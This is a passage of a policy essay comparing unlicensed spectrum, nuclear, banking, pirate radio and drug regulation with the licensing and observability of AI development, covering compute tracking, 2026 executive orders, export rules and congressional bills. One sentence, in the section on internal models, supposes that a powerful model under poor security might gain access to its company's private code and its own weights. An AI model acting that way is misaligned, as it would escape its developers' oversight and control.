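An unlicensed user gains no claim to a frequency by using it, must not cause harmful interference, and must accept interference from others (eCFR's *General conditions of operation*). If the FCC finds that a device is causing harmful interference, its operator must switch it off until the problem is fixed (FindLaw's *General conditions of operation*).

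These terms leave little license rent to defend. A mobile carrier can sell its spectrum license, sometimes for billions of dollars, but a router owner has no license to sell and cannot stop a neighbor from buying a router.

The FCC once issued individual licenses for citizens band (CB) radio, the short-range service popular with truckers. *Rent-Seeking for Spectrum Sharing* (Hazlett, 2023) quotes the FCC's later explanation that these licenses did not assign a frequency, a power level or hours of operation. Applicants did not have to show that they had money or technical skill. The FCC already approved each model of radio to ensure it used legal frequencies at legal power, so the user's license added almost nothing.

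### From 1985 to the 6 GHz band

The FCC had allowed some low-power devices without a license since 1938, but mostly for narrow uses that an industry had requested. In 1981 it began considering broader permission for spread spectrum, a technique with military origins that spreads a signal over a wide range of frequencies. Hewlett-Packard supported the idea, but most of the industry opposed it, according to a talk on the technology's history for IEEE 802, the committee that sets Wi-Fi standards. Cordless phone makers feared that the FCC would neglect their own request for spectrum (Marcus Spectrum Solutions' *Early Civil Spread Spectrum History*).

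On May 9, 1985, the FCC allowed spread-spectrum devices to operate at up to one watt, for almost any purpose, in three bands that microwave ovens and industrial equipment already used. It chose these bands partly because users of other bands did not want the new devices there. Michael Marcus, who worked on the decision, recalls it as an effort to remove outdated technical rules, with no particular product in mind, and does not claim to have foreseen wireless computer networks (Marcus (2009), in *Wi‐Fi and Bluetooth*).

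Bluetooth, which links devices a few meters apart, followed in 1998, and a widely used Wi-Fi standard followed in 1999. The FCC opened another 300 MHz around 5 GHz for unlicensed use in 1997 and 1,200 MHz at 6 GHz in April 2020. The 2020 addition was about five times as large as the three original bands combined.

The 6 GHz band already had licensed users, including utilities, public-safety agencies and others that depend on almost 98,000 microwave links. Unlicensed devices have to share the band without disrupting those users. Feld, of Public Knowledge, calls this arrangement an underlay. At first, the smallest portable devices could radiate only about 25 milliwatts. The FCC's *Unlicensed Use of the 6 GHz Band* (2026) allows a new class of device to radiate about 250 milliwatts in 850 MHz of the band. Such a device must determine its location and avoid certain frequencies inside exclusion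 zones around microwave receivers and radio telescopes. The rule took effect on April 27, 2026.

*CBRS Pricing Applied 6 GHz Band Could Raise Roughly $40 Billion*, on Roslyn Layton's website, instead proposes keeping the lower part of the band for Wi-Fi and auctioning the upper part to mobile carriers. An earlier auction raised $4.58 billion for 70 MHz of shared spectrum, and at the same price per megahertz, half of the 6 GHz band would raise about $39 billion. But prices tend to fall at higher frequencies, and selling so much at once would probably lower them further. RealClearPolicy's opinion article *6G Airwave Grab?* (2026) argues against giving carriers exclusive use of shared airwaves for 6G, because consumers could face fewer choices and higher prices.

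### Whether open bands produced more innovation

Yochai Benkler, a Harvard law professor, thinks open bands encourage innovation because a company can sell a new device without negotiating with whoever controls the spectrum. *Open Wireless vs. Licensed Spectrum* (Benkler 2012) surveyed seven American markets. Unlicensed or similarly shared bands carried about 80 percent of wireless health care, 70 percent of communications for smart electricity grids, and over 90 percent of data to tablets. Licensed networks led only in fleet management, and even there UPS, the largest commercial fleet owner, used open spectrum.

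People will use a free band whenever it is good enough, so high market shares do not prove that open bands caused more innovation. Benkler's comparison of American and European utilities is more informative. American utilities had a wide, open band below 1 GHz with fairly generous power limits, and about three-quarters of their smart-grid systems used open wireless networks. European utilities had little open spectrum in that range and tighter power limits. They used much less wireless communication, nearly all of it over licensed cellular networks. The two regions' electricity industries differ in other ways, but this is the pattern one would expect if access to spectrum affected what companies built.

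Hazlett replies that the most valuable wireless services, mobile voice and broadband, use exclusive licenses. A carrier that controls its frequencies gains from using them well. When the iPhone crowded AT&T's network after 2007, the company could add towers, buy more spectrum and charge heavy users more. Nobody has the same control over an open band. Benkler cites the same episode as evidence for open access, because AT&T also moved traffic to Wi-Fi. AT&T's use of both licensed spectrum and Wi-Fi suggests that the two systems complement each other. Wi-Fi carries data cheaply over the last few meters, but a phone on a highway needs a wide-area network, which someone has to pay to build.

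Hazlett, Palida and Weiss (2023), in *Governing complex externalities*, found that mobile spectrum carried much more useful traffic after the FCC let license holders choose their own technology and services. They compared modern cellular networks with the car phones of 1946 to 1978, which operated under rigid licenses. The study therefore supports flexible licenses over rigid ones but does not show that exclusive licenses are better than open bands.

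In *The Case for Liberal Spectrum Licenses* (2010), Hazlett and Leo also argue that better devices increase demand for spectrum, which worsens conflicts. In 2001 Hazlett predicted that successful open bands would become overcrowded. Benkler answers that equipment improved faster than the bands filled up. The top speed of Wi-Fi equipment rose from 2 megabits per second in 1998 to 1,300 in 2012, partly because new receivers could use the reflected signals that had once caused interference.

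By 2020 the original 2.4 GHz Wi-Fi band was crowded enough to degrade service in some built-up areas, according to Hackaday's *What Will You Do With An Extra 1.2 Gigahertz?* (2020). During the latest 6 GHz proceeding, Cisco and HP Enterprise told the FCC that their business customers' top request was more predictable and reliable Wi-Fi. They warned that the new higher-power devices could disturb other unlicensed users, whom the exclusion zones do not protect. Wi-Fi has kept growing despite the crowding, partly because the FCC has repeatedly opened more spectrum, which it then cannot sell for other uses.

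An open band can also fail because almost nobody uses it. In 1999 the FCC set aside 75 MHz near 5.9 GHz for short-range communication between cars and roadside equipment. By 2020, 99.9943 percent of vehicles lacked the unit needed to use the band, and the FCC moved 45 MHz of it to Wi-Fi. Hazlett blames the FCC's habit of choosing uses in advance. Benkler finds that open bands reserved for one purpose have done worse than general-purpose ones. The FCC left the choice of service largely to others under both the 1985 rules and the modern mobile licenses, and both have succeeded.

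### What a free band is worth

Nobody pays for access to an open band, so economists have to infer its value. Benkler reports estimates that Microsoft and Google paid for, as well as one from the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group. Hazlett (2025), in *Benefit–cost analysis in the 5.9 GHz band*, examines a later study by the think tank RAND, which he describes as industry-supported, and compares it with his own estimate. (Hazlett is an economist at Clemson University and belongs to a spectrum research center backed by the National Science Foundation.)

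| Sponsor or author | What the estimate covers | Method | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Wi-Fi in American homes | Value of extending home broadband over Wi-Fi | $4.3 to $12.6 billion a year |
| Google | Wi-Fi | Value of its extra speed | About $12 billion a year |
| Google | Wi-Fi | Share of cellular traffic that it carries | $25 billion a year |
| Consumer Federation of America | All unlicensed use | Market prices and mobile carriers' savings | About $50 billion a year |
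| RAND | 75 MHz more for Wi-Fi | Effects on national income, profits and consumers | About $110 billion a year |
| Hazlett | The same 75 MHz, as exclusive licenses | Prices of other licenses | About $4 billion, paid once |

The RAND figure is not credible. It puts the annual value of one small addition to Wi-Fi at more than twice the highest estimate for all unlicensed use. One of RAND's methods assumes that Americans would buy 118 million more laptops a year, although they bought only 29 million in 2021. Another treats one-time auction payments as annual. RAND also assumes large gains from Wi-Fi speeds far above the 99 megabits per second that the average home connection delivered in 2021, but faster Wi-Fi cannot make internet downloads faster than the home's connection allows.

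WiFiForward, a coalition that wanted the band for Wi-Fi, sponsored a more cautious study in 2020, but Hazlett finds a similar problem in it. Most of the study's estimated benefit comes from a statistical link between broadband speed and national income. If that link is applied to the past, faster broadband would account for 26 percent of the growth in American income per person from 1999 to 2021.

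Hazlett's $4 billion has a different weakness, which is that it estimates what mobile carriers would pay for exclusive control, and that depends on how much they expect to collect from customers. He adds the customers' own gains, using the FCC's rule of thumb that these are about ten times as large, for a total of about $44 billion. That is still a fiftieth of RAND's figure, which comes to $2.2 trillion when future years are included. But the larger total also measures the value of a mobile license, and an open band may be worth more or less.

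Hazlett wants bidders to compete over which rules a band should have, but the outcome of such an auction might not show which use is better. Suppose a band is worth $20 billion to society under an exclusive license, and a carrier can collect $4 billion of that. As an open band it is worth $30 billion, but router makers can collect only $1 billion, and each would rather let its rivals pay. The carrier wins the auction, and it would also win if the open band were worth only $10 billion.

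In 2011 a draft bill in the House of Representatives would have required device makers to win an auction before the FCC could open any new band to unlicensed use. Benkler compared this to letting a city build a park only if the public outbid every developer who wanted the land.

### Why certification works for a router

A router transmits at low power, so most of the people it can disturb live or work nearby. The usual harm is a slow connection, which ends when somebody changes the channel or switches off the router. Even if nobody complains to the FCC, the harm is still small.

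Approval also costs little per user because one test covers a whole product line. If testing a model costs $50,000 and the maker sells a million units, the test adds five cents to the price of each. Licensing a million owners at $50 each would cost $50 million. Because certified equipment is built to meet the rules, its owner can comply without understanding them.

Keeping approval inexpensive becomes harder as devices' transmit power rises. Apple, Broadcom and other companies told the FCC that devices able to comply with exclusion zones would need expensive new hardware and software, and that the modest power increase it first proposed would not justify the investment. Partly for this reason, the FCC allowed more power, accepting a greater potential for interference to make the safeguard worth building.

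Device limits don't control the total either. Unlike a national production quota, a power limit applies to each router separately, however many people buy one. The electric utility Evergy worried that unlicensed devices would together raise the background noise on its microwave links. If a link failed, it said, finding the responsible device would be "extremely difficult, if not impossible". The order to switch off an offending device is of little use if nobody can identify it.

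### When one transmitter can disturb a city

In open space, a signal's strength falls with the square of the distance. The distance at which it reaches a given strength therefore grows with the square root of the transmitter's power, and the area it covers grows in direct proportion to power. Suppose a router radiating 0.1 watts can disturb receivers within 50 meters. A 50,000-watt transmitter on the same frequency is 500,000 times as powerful. Buildings, hills and the curve of the earth would reduce its reach, but the simple calculation gives:

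| Transmitter | Distance | Area | People affected, at 2,000 per square kilometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 watts | 50 meters | 0.008 square kilometers | 16 |
| 50,000 watts | 35 kilometers | 3,900 square kilometers | 7.9 million |

Certifying a large transmitter would not prevent interference, because two perfectly built stations would still drown each other out if they operated in the same city on the same frequency. Somebody has to decide where each one operates, whether through a license or through the property rights that Coase preferred. Eight million people cannot easily bargain with a station owner the way a neighbor can ask the person next door to move a router.

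Switching off the station afterward may also be too late. A transmitter that powerful would be much easier to find than one faulty router among millions, so the FCC could probably stop it quickly, but it might already have blocked an ambulance call.

The 6 GHz rules fall between these extremes. Devices may use more power only under tighter control, and their exclusion zones grow with their power. The FCC relied on this when it allowed more power than it had first proposed. The Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for utilities, had commented that even at the power first proposed, the method for keeping devices out of risky areas would have to be "infallible". AT&T wanted the FCC to study devices already on the market first and to proceed in a way it could reverse. Reversal is difficult once people own millions of devices, because the FCC can stop approving a model much more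 easily than it can collect the units already in homes.

For activities that can cause large or irreversible harm, these cases favor checking each operator or site in advance, in addition to certifying the equipment. They do not show that the number of operators should be small. Interference limits how many radio stations can fit in a city, but two careful laboratories working with dangerous materials do not become unsafe because a third opens. Certification alone can be enough if the danger lies in the product's design and users cannot easily alter it, but users can easily alter freely downloadable AI models.

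## Observability: whether a regulator can see the activity it limits

Router owners need no license, and an electric utility doubted that anyone could find the particular device interfering with its microwave links. Regulators can have the same trouble finding unlicensed producers. A license keeps out only firms that obey the law and firms the regulator can catch, so if illegal producers are hard to find, it mostly restricts honest ones.

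Observability is how readily a regulator can detect an activity and tell who is doing it. It depends on three tests:

1. Does the activity leave a sign that outsiders can detect, such as a building, heat or a radio signal?
2. Can the regulator trace the sign to a person or company?
3. Does the activity depend on a chokepoint, an input or service that every producer needs and few suppliers control? The suppliers' records can reveal a producer that leaves no other sign.

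To enforce a limit, a regulator that has found the producer also needs legal authority over it and a penalty the producer fears. In 1964 Radio Caroline, a pop station, began broadcasting to Britain from a ship just outside British waters. The government knew where the ship was but had no power to close the station. In 1967 Parliament made it a crime for people in Britain to supply such ships or advertise on their stations, and most of the offshore stations soon closed.

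### Reactors, banks and transmitters

A power reactor passes all three tests. It takes years to build, sells its electricity through a public grid, and needs fuel that few companies make. Inspectors also keep accounts of the fuel:

missing material = opening stock + deliveries − shipments − closing stock

Reactor fuel comes in numbered assemblies, so any difference between the count and the records means that an assembly is missing or a record is wrong. Accounting is less exact at plants that handle nuclear material as powder or liquid. If a plant processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent, inspectors cannot reliably detect a loss of less than about 80 kilograms from the accounts alone. International inspectors consider 8 kilograms roughly enough for a bomb, so they also rely on seals, cameras and visits.

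An illegal bank has trouble hiding because it must attract depositors. It also needs deposit insurance to reassure them and access to the payment system to move their money, and the government controls both. But a visible bank can still hide its losses, as the Bank of Nova Scotia did with its unpublished reserve in 1931. The money-market funds of the 1970s were also visible, but the bank licensing rules did not cover them because the law did not treat them as banks.

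A radio station can reach listeners only by sending a signal that a regulator can also detect. To locate the transmitter, the regulator measures the signal's direction from two receivers and finds where the two lines cross. If the receivers are 10 kilometers apart and both lines run at 45 degrees to the line between them, the transmitter is about 7 kilometers from each. An error of 2 degrees would shift a line by about 250 meters at that distance, so agents drive closer and measure again.

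Pirate radio has nonetheless lasted for decades in New York and other American cities. Finding an antenna does not always identify the person who put it there. Transmitters are also cheap and widely sold, so there is no single point at which to cut off the supply. In 2020 Congress raised the maximum fine to $2 million and told the FCC to sweep the worst-affected cities every year. The FCC also warns landlords who let pirates use their buildings, since a building's owner is easier to identify than the broadcaster.

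### Drugs made outside the system

Few manufacturers are monitored as closely as those registered with the DEA. The agency sets their quotas in kilograms and can compare one company's purchases with another's sales.

Illicit fentanyl is nearly the opposite case. Its makers synthesize it from chemicals, so there are no poppy fields to photograph, and most of what reaches the United States comes from Mexico, beyond the reach of American inspectors. It is also about 50 times as strong as heroin, so a small volume supplies many users. The entire legal quota for 2026 would fit in a van. Governments have tried to control the supply of ingredients, but with limited success because many of these chemicals also have lawful uses.

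Limiting legal makers therefore does not necessarily limit supply. When the pills that people misused came mainly from licensed factories, a lower oxycodone quota could have reduced the number available. The DEA keeps excellent accounts of legal fentanyl, but cutting its quota to zero today would take an important painkiller away from hospitals and leave the illegal product on the street.

### Whether AI training leaves a sign

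AI development may be harder to observe than any of these, according to Koonin (2026), a physicist and former Energy Department official. *Regulating AI Development* compares AI with nuclear and biological weapons. Nuclear weapons programs are the easiest of the three to detect, because they need large plants and rare materials, although Iraq, North Korea and Libya all evaded inspectors for a time. Biological weapons are harder to detect, but companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, and a government that vaccinated its people before an attack would leave traces.

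Koonin thinks AI leaves no comparable signs for a regulator to observe. A data center that trains a language model differs from one that forecasts the weather "only in degree, not in kind". The methods are public, anyone can rent chips, and a finished model is a file that people can copy in seconds. Koonin concludes that a government can make its own companies more accountable but cannot constrain AI development worldwide.

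The main reply is that a large enough difference in degree is easy to see. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that training a frontier model can take thousands of specialized chips in a building that uses a great deal of electricity. They consider computing power easier to detect, measure and withhold than data, algorithms or finished models.

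The largest AI data centers are conspicuous. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates their size from satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch, a research group, put SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee at 946 megawatts in November 2026, and a site that Anthropic and Amazon run at New Carlisle at 1,037 megawatts. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. About 80 percent of Epoch's estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which for Colossus 2 means between 676 and 1,324 megawatts, and the site would be conspicuous at either size.

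Outsiders can estimate a data center's capacity without the host country's help. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the capacity of a site in Inner Mongolia, China, at 170 megawatts, based partly on satellite images of the site and a model of its cooling equipment. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as an independent check because permits and company publications are not enough on their own.

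Smaller sites are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that outsiders can still detect most sites with the computing power of 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Such sites draw about 10 megawatts, roughly a hundredth of Colossus 2's capacity. Below that size, data centers look much more like ordinary commercial buildings. In one test, software recognized every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their threshold rests on this single analysis, that intelligence agencies may do better, and that a government determined to hide a larger site might succeed.

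The production of advanced AI chips depends on a few companies. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced processors, and three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. A regulator could follow chips from the factory without finding the buildings they end up in. Using Epoch's data, Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them, and attribute another 1.1 million to China without naming an owner. The remaining 3.4 million belong to small known companies and unknown owners.

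A nuclear plant operator that could not account for a fifth of its fuel would be in serious trouble. But these chip estimates come from outsiders, who cannot demand sales records. A government with that power could probably account for many more chips, at least new ones.

The evidence supports Koonin's point that a data center's exterior does not show what is happening inside, but it counts against the broader claim that AI development has no observable footprint. Koonin's example of an invisible project is a model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is small by the standards of the 2026 frontier.

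### Who is using the chips

A regulator that finds a data center still can't infer which developer is using it or what training runs take place there. Colossus 2 belongs to SpaceX, but Epoch AI lists an agreement for Anthropic to use it from June 2026. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates what each developer uses separately from what it owns, because some developers rent most of their computing power. A single site can also run many jobs for many customers, and Epoch AI thinks most AI computing probably does not go to frontier AI.

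Outsiders cannot see who is using rented computing power, but the cloud company that supplies it has a record of who the user is. At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Sastry and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies to verify their customers' identities, as banks do, and to report very large users. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government needs a scheme like this to learn how Chinese companies use computing power and get around existing rules.

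For years American export controls did not cover rented chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that controls exports, decided in 2009 that selling remote computing was not an export and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not import a chip could therefore rent the same chip in another country.

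BIS narrowed this exception with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. A supplier now needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those countries. Data centers that already serve such customers have until February 17, 2027 to get a license.

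The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. They would draw less than one megawatt, far less than the data centers that satellite images reliably reveal, so BIS will have to rely mainly on what suppliers and data center operators know about their customers.

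The rule also shows how a chokepoint can extend a government's authority. The United States does not license data centers in Malaysia, but it can control American chips wherever they go, even inside foreign equipment. Britain similarly used its power over suppliers against the offshore radio stations. Suppliers now also need a license to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. American companies are exempt, though Stan (2026) says in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that they must file monthly reports. BIS has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and other penalties.

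Americans can estimate the size of the Horinger site from satellite images, but they cannot shut it down by withholding Nvidia's products because it uses Huawei's Ascend chips.

### What could make training harder to see

Better algorithms reduce the number of chips that a given ability requires. *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, an essay from the time when GPT-4 was a leading model, notes that training an image classifier to the same standard became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 100,000 chips to train today, and the number falls at the same rate while the length of the training run stays the same:

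chips needed after t years = 100,000 × 44^(−t/7)

The number falls to 10,000 after about four years and three months, and to 1,000 after about eight and a half years. Language models may improve faster or more slowly than image classifiers did, and faster chips would reduce the number further. Either way, a regulator who wanted to keep controlling a particular ability would have to look for ever smaller sites.

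The essay warns that this would require "increasingly draconian surveillance measures". One of the proposed international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would already monitor groups of chips as small as 16 H100s. Sastry and colleagues would exempt small-scale computing to protect privacy, which is reasonable, but the exemption would also cover any dangerous model that can be trained with little computing.

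A regulator who wants to license only frontier developers has an easier task, because the frontier advances too. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If leading developers keep using more computing power, their largest projects will remain visible even as older abilities become cheap to reproduce.

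Developers can also spread training over several sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) reports that the growing success of this approach makes undeclared projects harder for inspectors to find, since each site can be smaller. The BIS rule counts linked data centers as one, but officials first have to know that they are linked. Tracking chips from the factory is less affected, because a chip is equally traceable in a large building or a small one. But this doesn't help officials find the untracked chips that people already own.

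The greatest weakness of a limit on developers is that models can be copied. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on an inexpensive portable drive. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) observes that moving reactors, fuel or centrifuges across a border is relatively easy to notice. But very little can prevent the spread of a model that its developer has released openly, and thieves could copy a model its developer meant to keep private.

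The November rule removed most of an earlier framework that had included export controls on some model weights, the files that hold a model's parameters. It therefore focuses on hardware, which officials have a better chance of tracking.

In October 2026, Epoch found that the best model with downloadable weights had the cyber abilities that the leading closed models had six or seven months earlier. The gap may differ for other abilities. If the gap in cyber abilities persists, keeping a company out of frontier development delays its access to a given level of them by little more than half a year, because it can then download an open model instead of training its own.

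### Seeing a training run and seeing a model in use

Different people can observe each stage of a model's life:

| Activity | Who can readily observe it |
|---|---|
| Making advanced chips | Inspectors at a small number of factories |
| Building a very large data center | Anyone with satellite images |
| Training a model on rented chips | The developer and, in part, the owner of the chips |
| Using a model through its developer's service | The developer |
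| Running a downloaded copy | The user |

Sastry and colleagues argue that governments cannot prevent the worst harms by regulating use alone. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy, so a copy can run on equipment that nobody would notice. Even a small amount of equipment can be enough to cause great harm, for example if somebody uses a model to design a dangerous virus. Sastry and colleagues conclude that governments must also regulate development, and that tracking chips is the most practical way to observe it.

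Koonin reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that governments can regulate the use of AI within their borders but have little hope of controlling its development. The disagreement arises partly because Koonin is thinking of lenders, employers and hospitals, which regulators already know and can inspect, while Sastry and colleagues are more worried about criminals and hostile governments running stolen or freely available models. A hospital that uses AI resembles a registered drug manufacturer, whose records the DEA can check, while a criminal with a downloaded model is more like an illicit fentanyl maker.

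A developer can also use a powerful model inside the company without releasing it. Sastry and colleagues think such a model could be especially dangerous if security is poor, because it might gain access to the company's private code and its own weights. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), secret internal models are harder to monitor than ones that outsiders can use. Satellite images would show that the company had the chips to run such a model, but a regulator would need an inspector, a whistleblower or the company's records to learn what the company was doing with them.

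## How far each feature carries over to AI

As of December 2026, no federal law requires a license to train or release an AI model. But the government has restricted one company's models and delayed another's launch, and several bills in Congress would make approval mandatory. None of the older industries closely resembles AI, so each feature that kept firms out needs a separate comparison.

### Orders and bills in 2026

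On June 2, 2026, President Trump ordered security agencies to build a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). A model above a certain threshold counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers can voluntarily let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before they give it to other trusted partners. Under Section 3(c) of the order, none of this can be read as authority for mandatory licensing.

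Tech Policy Press reported that some officials had talked of an "FDA for AI", an agency that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. The White House could not have created one alone because, as Just Security pointed out, mandatory licensing would need authority from an existing statute or a new law.

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Center for American Progress reported in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that this removed them from public access, while the Brennan Center (2026) described a ban on foreign users. Both accounts could be right if Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from Americans. On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners. The administration had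 cleared a broad launch by July 8.

The think tank Foundation for American Innovation also described the result as a de facto licensing regime in *What Should Be Done* (2026), and complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. The government finished its framework in August but still had not published it in mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). In September the White House also announced another executive order and an accord with AI companies, which the vice president presented as an alternative to regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

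Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a much stricter system in September 2026. Their bill would permanently ban superintelligence, defined broadly enough to include systems that match human abilities across many tasks. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill was unlikely to pass the Republican Congress of the time, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), but Democrats take control in January.

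Neither the order nor the bill sets a fixed number of developers. The order sets up a voluntary framework. The bill would create a conditional standard after the pause, and its ban on superintelligence would apply to everyone.

Three other proposals would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The table uses the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

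| Proposal | Who tests the models | What the government requires |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | Compliance with federal safety standards |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organizations | No binding federal safety standards |

### What approval would add to the cost of a model

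Licensing costs would reduce the number of AI developers only if they were large compared with what developers already spend, which they probably would not be for the biggest companies. In the earlier free-entry model, the number of firms plus one is inversely proportional to the square root of the fixed cost. Suppose each developer spends $10 billion on its models and approval costs another $100 million. The number of firms plus one falls by 0.5 percent, which is unlikely to drive anyone out. If each developer spends only $200 million, the same approval cost reduces that number by 18 percent. The effect of licensing on the number of developers therefore depends largely on whether small developers need a license.

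Waiting and uncertainty may burden applicants more than the review itself. The Sanders–Casar bill would create the same problem as the two-step licensing of American reactors in the 1970s. A company could file an acceptable plan, spend months training a model, and then learn that the department wanted changes. The NRC eventually let reactor vendors settle a design before construction, but an AI regulator would find it harder to offer early approval because developers cannot fully predict a model's abilities before they train it.

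OpenAI waited about 12 days for its broad launch, while TerraPower waited 18 months for its construction permit. But downloadable models are only six or seven months behind the leading models in cyber abilities, so a six-month review would use up most of a leading developer's advantage. During the review, an established company could keep selling its older, approved models, while a startup with a single model would have nothing to sell. A slow review could therefore protect existing developers even if every applicant paid the same fee and waited the same time.

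### Whether developers can leave

Koonin argues that bank supervision works because banks cannot escape it. They need a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank. An AI developer that found American supervision intolerable could move abroad, spread its work across countries, or release its models for anyone to download.

The first half of this argument fits the history of banking well, since deposit insurance gave federal officials much of their power over new state banks. But the largest AI developers depend on the United States more than the second half assumes. They need American customers, data centers they cannot move, and chips that the US government can control even abroad. In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI restricted their models under pressure instead of leaving. However, these restrictions were new, and OpenAI's lasted less than two weeks. A pause of several years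 would give companies a much stronger reason to leave.

Releasing a model openly is the more worrying way to avoid licensing, because nobody can recall the copies. A developer that expected the government to refuse a license could publish its model first. The threat of prison might deter its managers, but not a foreign company with no staff or property in the United States.

Foreign models also give American customers an alternative to licensed ones. Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor already use Chinese models with downloadable weights, according to a report by two House committee chairmen, covered in The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026). The report found that American companies like these models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customize. Savers in the 1970s left licensed banks for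 money-market funds for a similar reason.

RANE (2026), a risk analysis company, warned that restrictions on American releases could help Chinese developers win foreign sales. Koonin calls rules that slow only Western developers "strategic abdication dressed in the language of precaution". Sanders and Casar's bill would address this concern partly by directing the government to seek international agreements to ban superintelligence. Koonin expects countries to break such agreements once compliance becomes burdensome, as he thinks they have done with climate agreements.

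A government could also restrict the substitutes. The House chairmen recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. A rule like that would be fairly easy to enforce against a company like Airbnb, but almost impossible against someone with a downloaded copy at home.

### What a developer would lose by gambling

The banking research suggests that companies behave more carefully when they have valuable future profits to lose. OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026). In the earlier model, a bank stays careful if

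(1 − p)δV ≥ pg − π

π is this period's profit from careful business, g is the profit if a gamble succeeds, p is the chance that it succeeds, and δV is the charter value. For OpenAI, π is about −$10.9 billion a quarter. If it expected losses of that size forever, it would lose nothing by forfeiting a license. Its investors presumably expect large profits later, so whether caution is worthwhile depends on how large those profits are.

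If OpenAI could break even this quarter by rushing out a model without proper tests, g would be zero and the condition would become (1 − p)δV ≥ $10.9 billion. The last column shows a weaker incentive, where rushing only reduces the loss by $1 billion. As in the banking model, owners whose gamble fails get nothing.

| Chance of disaster | Future profits needed if rushing eliminates the loss | Future profits needed if rushing cuts the loss by $1 billion |
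|---|---|---|
| 10% | $109 billion | $20 billion |
| 1% | $1,090 billion | $110 billion |
| 0.1% | $10,900 billion | $1,010 billion |

A company with expected profits worth $500 billion would refuse both gambles with a 10 percent chance of disaster but accept both with a 0.1 percent chance. The public might reasonably consider a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe far too high. Charter value is therefore a poor safeguard against the unlikely but enormous accidents that most worry supporters of AI licensing.

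A developer with a popular product also has large profits to lose, even in a market open to rivals, as long as it would lose the right to operate after an accident.

Under the June order, a developer has no license to lose. A 2025 Senate bill, reproduced by Congress.wiki, would fine developers at least $1 million a day for violations. At the minimum rate, a violation lasting the whole third quarter would have cost OpenAI $92 million, less than 1 percent of its loss that quarter. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar call for a "corporate death penalty" and up to 20 years in prison, but their summary applies these penalties to people and companies that try to violate or evade the bill's pauses and prohibitions. A developer that followed the rules and still had an accident might keep its license. The SAFE draft would cover more of these cases by holding developers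 liable when their models take unintended actions against other people, although a company cannot pay more than it has.

A threat to revoke a license is also less believable when the government needs the license holder. The Center for American Progress identifies three American developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as clearly ahead of the rest. Officials might hesitate to close one of three companies they consider essential to national security, just as Canada would have struggled to let one of its largest banks fail. If a license is worth $300 billion but there is only a 10 percent chance that the government would revoke it after an accident, the expected penalty is $30 billion, so the threat deters no better than certain revocation of a $30 billion license. Restricting entry may increase the value of a license while making the government less willing to revoke it.

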